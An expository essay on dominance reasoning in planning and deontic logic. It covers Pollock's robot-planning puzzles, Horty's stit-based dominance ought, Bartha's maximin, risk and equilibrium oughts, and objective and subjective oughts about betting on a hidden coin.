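In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that we can't choose plans by comparing their expected values. For example, an office robot might have to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. The first office is easier to reach, so that plan has the higher expected value. But if we add "then recharge the battery" to the plan for the second office, the longer plan has the higher value. We can then add the same step to the plan for the first office, another errand to the plan for the second, and so on. Almost every plan has a better competitor, so a robot that could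 adopt only plans without a better competitor would hardly ever adopt any.

Pollock gives an example against forbidding plans that combine unrelated errands. An agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Carrying both at once might damage the springs, so the agent should make two trips, and that plan combines two separate errands.

Dominance has the same problem. If recharging is worth more than the difference between the offices in every state, then going to the second office and recharging dominates going to the first without recharging. Going to the first office and recharging then dominates both. In a finite list of plans, at least one is undominated, because dominance can't be circular. Pollock would reply that a robot exploring a planet doesn't start with a finite list.

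He also points out that plans interact. Suppose the courier has promised to collect a crate from the ferry terminal on the far side. Taking the bridge still delivers the parcel sooner in any weather, but it may now require a long detour to collect the crate. A planner would miss this if it looked only at delivery times instead of comparing whole histories. The elementary proof still holds, but U(p, s) has no definite value until we know what else the courier will do.

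Pollock's solution is to compare master plans. An agent's master plan combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. This is much smaller than a universal plan, which would prescribe an action for every situation. Even an agent that noticed only 300 yes-or-no features would need a universal plan covering 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. Pollock judges master plans by expected value, and he aims to find good ones and improve them, since there may be no best one. We could also compare master plans by dominance, keeping the rest of the courier's plan fixed and swapping the bridge for the ferry. The result might change whenever the courier took on another job.

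Dominance is much less useful for deciding whether to adopt a new plan. In one of Pollock's puzzles, a table holds 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block, which earns $100 if it succeeds. Each block has a 50% chance of being greasy. The arm always removes a block that isn't greasy, but it removes a greasy one only one time in ten. Everyone Pollock asked quickly saw that the best plan is to press each button once. The chance of success is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so each press gains $53 on average. But pressing doesn't dominate doing nothing, because in any state where the arm would fail, the press loses $2. Nearly every plan that uses resources and might fail has this problem. Dominance does at least rule out pressing the button for a block that the agent knows is gone.

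## Dominance as a test of what an agent ought to do

In the same year as the planning paper, Horty applied dominance to deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In *Agency and obligation* (1996), and then in the book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), he used dominance to define what an agent ought to do, and argued that this can differ from what it ought to be that the agent does. Deontic logicians had often assumed that the two are the same, and "Arthur ought to visit his mother" does seem to mean much the same as "it ought to be that Arthur visits his mother".

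### Seeing to it that

Horty bases his account on the stit operator ("sees to it that"), which comes from Belnap and Perloff. Let h be a history through the moment m, and let K be the agent's choice that contains h. The agent sees to it that A, at m along h, if K guarantees A, meaning that A is true at m along every history in K.

A courier who drives over the bridge sees to it that the parcel arrives today, because it arrives today whether the weather is clear (h₁) or foggy (h₂). A courier who takes the ferry on a clear morning (h₃) also gets the parcel there today, but doesn't see to it that it arrives today, because the same choice contains the foggy history h₄, in which it doesn't. That courier also doesn't see to it that the parcel fails to arrive today, because it does arrive in h₃.

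By this definition the courier also sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4, since that is true along every history. A stricter operator, the deliberative stit, also requires A to be false along at least one history through m. Horty uses the simpler operator in his account of obligation.

### A bet nobody has to take

Suppose an agent has $5 and can stake it on the toss of a coin. Heads pays $10 and tails pays nothing. Four histories run through the moment of choice:

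| History | The agent | The coin | The agent ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | gambles | heads | $10 |
| g₂ | gambles | tails | $0 |
| g₃ | keeps the $5 | heads | $5 |
| g₄ | keeps the $5 | tails | $5 |

Most people would say that the agent has no duty to gamble. But on the usual account, "it ought to be that A" is true at a moment if A is true along all the best histories through it. Here the only best history is g₁, and the agent gambles in g₁, so the account implies that it ought to be that the agent gambles. Inserting the stit operator doesn't avoid this result, because along g₁ the agent also sees to it that the agent gambles, and so it ought to be that the agent sees to it.

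The philosopher Paul Bartha finds the example completely convincing. In a review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, Bartha (2002) adds that the result is doubly strange because it holds whatever the odds. It would still follow if the coin landed heads once in a million tosses.

The trouble is that the agent can't choose g₁. The agent can only choose {g₁, g₂}, and the coin does the rest. Horty therefore compares choices instead of histories:

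1. Each history has a value, which is a real number. Higher values are better.
2. A state is a combination of choices, one for each of the other agents. As *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) explains, an agent cannot influence what all the others choose, so we can treat their joint choice as a state of nature.
3. A choice K′ weakly dominates a choice K if, within each state, every history in K′ is at least as good as every history in K. In symbols, Value(h) ≤ Value(h′) for every state S, every h in K ∩ S and every h′ in K′ ∩ S.
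4. K′ strictly dominates K if K′ weakly dominates K and K does not weakly dominate K′.
5. A choice is optimal if no available choice strictly dominates it.

Under the dominance ought, an agent with finitely many choices ought to see to it that A exactly when A holds along every history in every optimal choice.

To apply this to the bet, let a second agent determine how the coin lands. The states are {g₁, g₃} for heads and {g₂, g₄} for tails. Gambling yields $10 in the heads state and $0 in the tails state, while not gambling yields $5 in both. Neither choice dominates the other, so both are optimal. One guarantees that the agent gambles and the other that the agent doesn't, so the agent has no duty to do either.

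Horty needed a more general rule for cases with infinitely many choices, where there may be no optimal choice. Suppose two people each name a whole number and the larger number wins. Whatever number you name, a bigger one would have been better. Under Horty's rule, you ought to see to it that A if every choice that fails to guarantee A is strictly dominated by some choice that guarantees A, and every choice that weakly dominates this second choice also guarantees A. So you ought to name a number above 1,000, although there is no particular number you ought to name. The rule also offers an answer to Pollock's worry about robots with endless lists of plans. If every plan without a recharging step is worse than some plan with one, and no plan better than that one omits the step, the robot ought to recharge even though it has no best plan.

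The elementary proof about expected utility also applies to these oughts if there are finitely many choices and every state has a probability above zero. Under these conditions, no strictly dominated choice can have the highest expected utility. Any choice with the highest expected utility is therefore optimal in Horty's sense, and guarantees whatever all the optimal choices guarantee. So we can conclude, without knowing the probabilities, that an agent who maximises expected utility will satisfy every dominance ought.

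### Oughts and rankings of plans

Horty's account and the planning model both use branching time, independence, and what decision theorists call sure-thing reasoning. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which applies Horty's logic to self-driving vehicles, uses that term for preferring one action to another regardless of what the other agents do.

The two comparisons are very close for plans with a single step. If the agent's actual history h belongs to the state S, the natural selection function returns all the histories in K′ ∩ S, so the reconstructed definition of plan dominance compares exactly the same pairs of histories as Horty's. Horty does not need a selection function because intersecting a choice with a state has the same effect. He must still assume that the other agents would have chosen as they did if the agent had chosen differently.

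Horty traces his dominance ordering to the decision-theoretic study of choice under uncertainty. The references in *Agency and obligation* include Savage's book and three of Thomason's papers, but not the planning paper. It is safer to conclude that Horty was using the same ideas on two problems at once than that one work grew out of the other.

The problems do call for different answers. Suppose the courier could also use a tunnel, which is faster than the bridge in fog and slower in clear weather. The planning model leaves the bridge and the tunnel unranked. The dominance ought doesn't select a route either, but if both guarantee delivery today, the courier ought to see to it that the parcel arrives today. But a ranking can help when the best plan falls through. If the bridge and tunnel both close, a planner can use it to compare the remaining plans, while the original ought gives no guidance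 about them.

Another difference is that Horty gives histories numerical values, while the planning model only orders them and may leave some pairs unranked. Horty's definition uses only the order of the values, so the numbers' only effect is to make every pair of histories comparable. Horty's model therefore cannot represent a courier who is unable to weigh the toll against half an hour.

The values are also the same for everyone, which Bartha thinks is a mistake outside utilitarian ethics. In the gambling case, g₁ is the best history only from the gambler's point of view. If we count the bookmaker's money equally, all the outcomes are equally good, because whatever one side gains the other loses. Bartha suggests replacing the bet with a decision about whether to allow research that might produce cheap energy or a nuclear disaster.

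A harder case is the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two people does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if both are selfish. Horty proves that whenever a group makes an optimal choice, each member does too, which seems to rule out such conflicts. Bartha recommends letting values vary between agents and replacing numbers with a preference ordering that may be partial, as the ordering in the planning model already was.

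The treatment of nature makes the biggest practical difference. In the planning model, a history records the acts of nature and of other agents, but Horty's states consist only of other agents' choices. If the weather is not an agent, the courier faces a single state containing all four histories. As with rewinding, we then have to compare crossing the bridge in fog with taking the ferry in clear weather, so the bridge no longer dominates and the courier has no duty to take it.

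Horty offers this restriction only as a first approximation. We can remove it by treating the weather as an agent. Bartha later proposed a less artificial approach that counts coin tosses and similar chance mechanisms as independent factors alongside agents. This works only if the mechanism operates at the moment of choice, regardless of what the agent chooses. If the coin is tossed only when the agent gambles, there is no state in which the coin lands heads and the agent keeps the $5, so we need another way to represent chance.

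### Stronger oughts

Even with nature included, dominance leaves many choices undecided. Under dominance, an agent who knows that the coin lands heads 99 times in 100 still has no duty to take the bet. Bartha developed three stronger oughts within Horty's framework, for ignorance, risk and zero-sum games. He wanted to show that deontic logic could serve as a framework for decision theory, with more demanding principles added as needed.

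For choices under ignorance, Bartha uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Keeping the $5 guarantees $5, while gambling might leave the agent with nothing, so the agent ought not to gamble. But plain maximin can conflict with dominance. Suppose a child's version of the bet pays $10 on heads and returns the $5 on tails. The worst outcome is $5 whether or not the child bets, so the options tie under maximin, although betting dominates. Bartha therefore compares worst outcomes only when neither choice weakly dominates the other.

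This maximin ought includes every dominance ought and adds more, without using probabilities. But the additional oughts assume such extreme caution that an agent would have to refuse a $5 bet with a 99% chance of winning a million dollars. They also lack the guarantee that dominance provides, because under many assignments of probabilities the forbidden choice has the higher expected utility.

To handle risk, Bartha adds the probability of each outcome, given the agent's choice and the state. The values of the outcomes can remain imprecise. Suppose keeping the money is worth 5, winning at least 9 and losing at least 2, and the coin is fair. Gambling then has an expected utility of at least 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5, so the agent ought to gamble. This case would be undecided under dominance, and the bet would be forbidden under maximin because 2 is less than 5.

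Zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, raise a different difficulty. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin at the same time. If the coins match, the first player wins $1 from the second, and otherwise the second wins $1 from the first. Neither heads nor tails dominates. But the first player could also choose at random, showing heads with probability p. The first player's expected winnings are then 2p − 1 dollars if the other player shows heads and 1 − 2p if the other shows tails. At p = 0.7, the first player has an expected loss of 40 cents if the other shows tails. The best worst case is an expected value of zero, which only p = ½ guarantees.

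Bartha's equilibrium ought ranks these randomised strategies by their lowest expected utility, so the player ought to choose p = ½. He adds them to the tree as extra choices at the same moment. If the player used a randomising device first and showed the coin later, the later moment would look just like the original game, and randomising would not change what the player ought to do there.

Bentzen (2011) also generalises Horty's ought, to account for trust. In his examples, agents can't expect to reach the best outcomes alone, but relying on each other exposes them to greater damage. Sure-thing reasoning doesn't justify taking that risk.

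### Betting on a hidden coin

In the gambling case, the coin landed at the moment of the agent's choice. Moving the toss earlier has a surprising effect. Suppose someone places a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and hides it from the agent. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, describe a version with these payoffs:

| | The coin is heads up | The coin is tails up |
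|---|---|---|
| Bet heads | €10 | €0 |
| Bet tails | €0 | €10 |
| Refrain | €5 | €5 |

In the tree, the two positions of the coin are now different moments. At the heads moment, betting heads is certain to win €10, so it is the only optimal choice. At the tails moment, only betting tails is optimal. The agent therefore ought to gamble at both moments, so it knows that it ought to gamble without knowing which moment it is in. Yet gambling could leave the agent with nothing, while refraining is certain to pay €5.

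Changing the payoff for refraining causes other problems. If refraining also pays €10, it is clearly the sensible thing to do, because it pays as much as a correct bet without the risk. But at each moment the correct bet is optimal too, so the agent has no duty to refrain. If refraining pays nothing, the agent knows that it ought to win, but this doesn't help it choose a bet.

These puzzles arise because the tree leaves out what the agent knows, as it did with the courier's call to the harbour office. They occur when the best option depends on a fact that the agent can't find out. The choice between bridge and ferry doesn't raise them, because the bridge is better whether or not fog has already formed.

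In *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, Horty and Pacuit (2017) add types of action to the tree. "Betting heads" is then one type of action that the agent can perform at either moment, with different results. This lets them define what an agent can knowingly do, rather than what it might do by luck. Horty used action types to define an ought that solves the puzzles.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen accept that the solution works but object to two of its requirements. Knowledge must relate whole moments, so agents can't know which action they are performing. Moments that an agent can't tell apart must also offer the same types of action, and no finite set of axioms in the original language can capture this.

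Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, had proposed a different repair. They keep Horty's ought as an objective ought and add a subjective one. Because the agent can't distinguish betting heads at the heads moment from betting heads at the tails moment, they group the histories in which the agent bets heads at either moment. One action subjectively dominates another if it does at least as well at every moment the agent can't rule out, but not vice versa. The agent subjectively ought to see to whatever every subjectively undominated action guarantees at all those moments.

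In the table, no row dominates another when refraining pays €5, so the agent has no subjective duty to gamble. When refraining pays €10, it dominates both bets, so the agent ought to refrain. When refraining pays nothing, both bets dominate it, so the agent ought to bet. But the agent has no subjective duty to win, because neither bet guarantees a win. These answers are right, and they come from treating the coin's hidden position as a state, as a planner naturally would.

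The repair is also restrictive, because in these models an agent knows only what its own action guarantees. Knowing something therefore amounts to knowingly doing it, which makes it hard to represent an agent who can read the label on the coin but can't act on it.

Subjective dominance still does not determine which bet the agent ought to place. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) therefore add probabilities that represent the agent's beliefs. On their account, given its beliefs, the agent ought to bring about whatever follows from every action with the highest expected utility. If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the coin is heads up, it ought to bet heads, because that has an expected value of €8, against €5 for refraining and €2 for betting tails.

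Thomason and Horty take an example from the 1982 film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly unless the patient has fasted for at least eight hours. Because of a mistake in the chart, the anaesthesiologist doesn't learn that the patient ate a full meal an hour before admission. She gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies. She caused the death, but it seems wrong to blame her, because given her justified beliefs she did what she ought to have done. An account of ought that ignores belief can't distinguish causing the death from being to blame for it. But including beliefs in the model brings back the numbers that dominance was meant to avoid.

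### What an agent must be able to do

Horty's logic is the most studied stit logic of obligation, according to *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024). Murakami gave a complete set of axioms for it in 2004, and the 2024 paper gives automated procedures that determine whether a formula is valid and produce a certificate of the result. Researchers agree less about what obligations should imply.

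Most philosophers accept some form of the principle that "ought" implies "can". van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, which they wrote for a 2020 conference, distinguish ten readings of it. Four of them show what is at stake when we apply them to the courier's duty to deliver the parcel today:

| Reading | If the agent ought to see to it that A | Does the courier meet it? |
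|---|---|---|
| Ability | some choice guarantees A | Yes, by taking the bridge |
| Violability | A might turn out false | Yes, if the ferry doesn't sail |
| Refrainability | some choice does not guarantee A | Yes, by taking the ferry |
| Control | one choice guarantees A and another guarantees that A is false | No, because the ferry might sail |

Horty's logic implies the ability reading but not the other three, so it allows vacuous duties, such as a duty to see to it that 2 + 2 = 4. Every choice guarantees this, so every optimal choice does. Requiring violability would remove such duties. Requiring control would go too far, since the courier would lose the duty to deliver the parcel today just because the alternative might also succeed. Van Berkel and Lyon themselves call that reading "perhaps too strong".

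To compare the readings, they give up Horty's values and represent obligation more directly, by marking some histories as ideal for each agent. They can then add or remove principles one at a time and prove which readings imply others. Marking histories directly also separates obligation from dominance, since whether a history is ideal no longer has to depend on how it compares with others.

None of these four readings requires the agent to know which choice to make. When refraining pays nothing, the person betting on the hidden coin satisfies the ability reading, because one of the bets is certain to win, though the person doesn't know which. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca's subjective ought is stricter, since it applies only when the agent can knowingly bring about the result.
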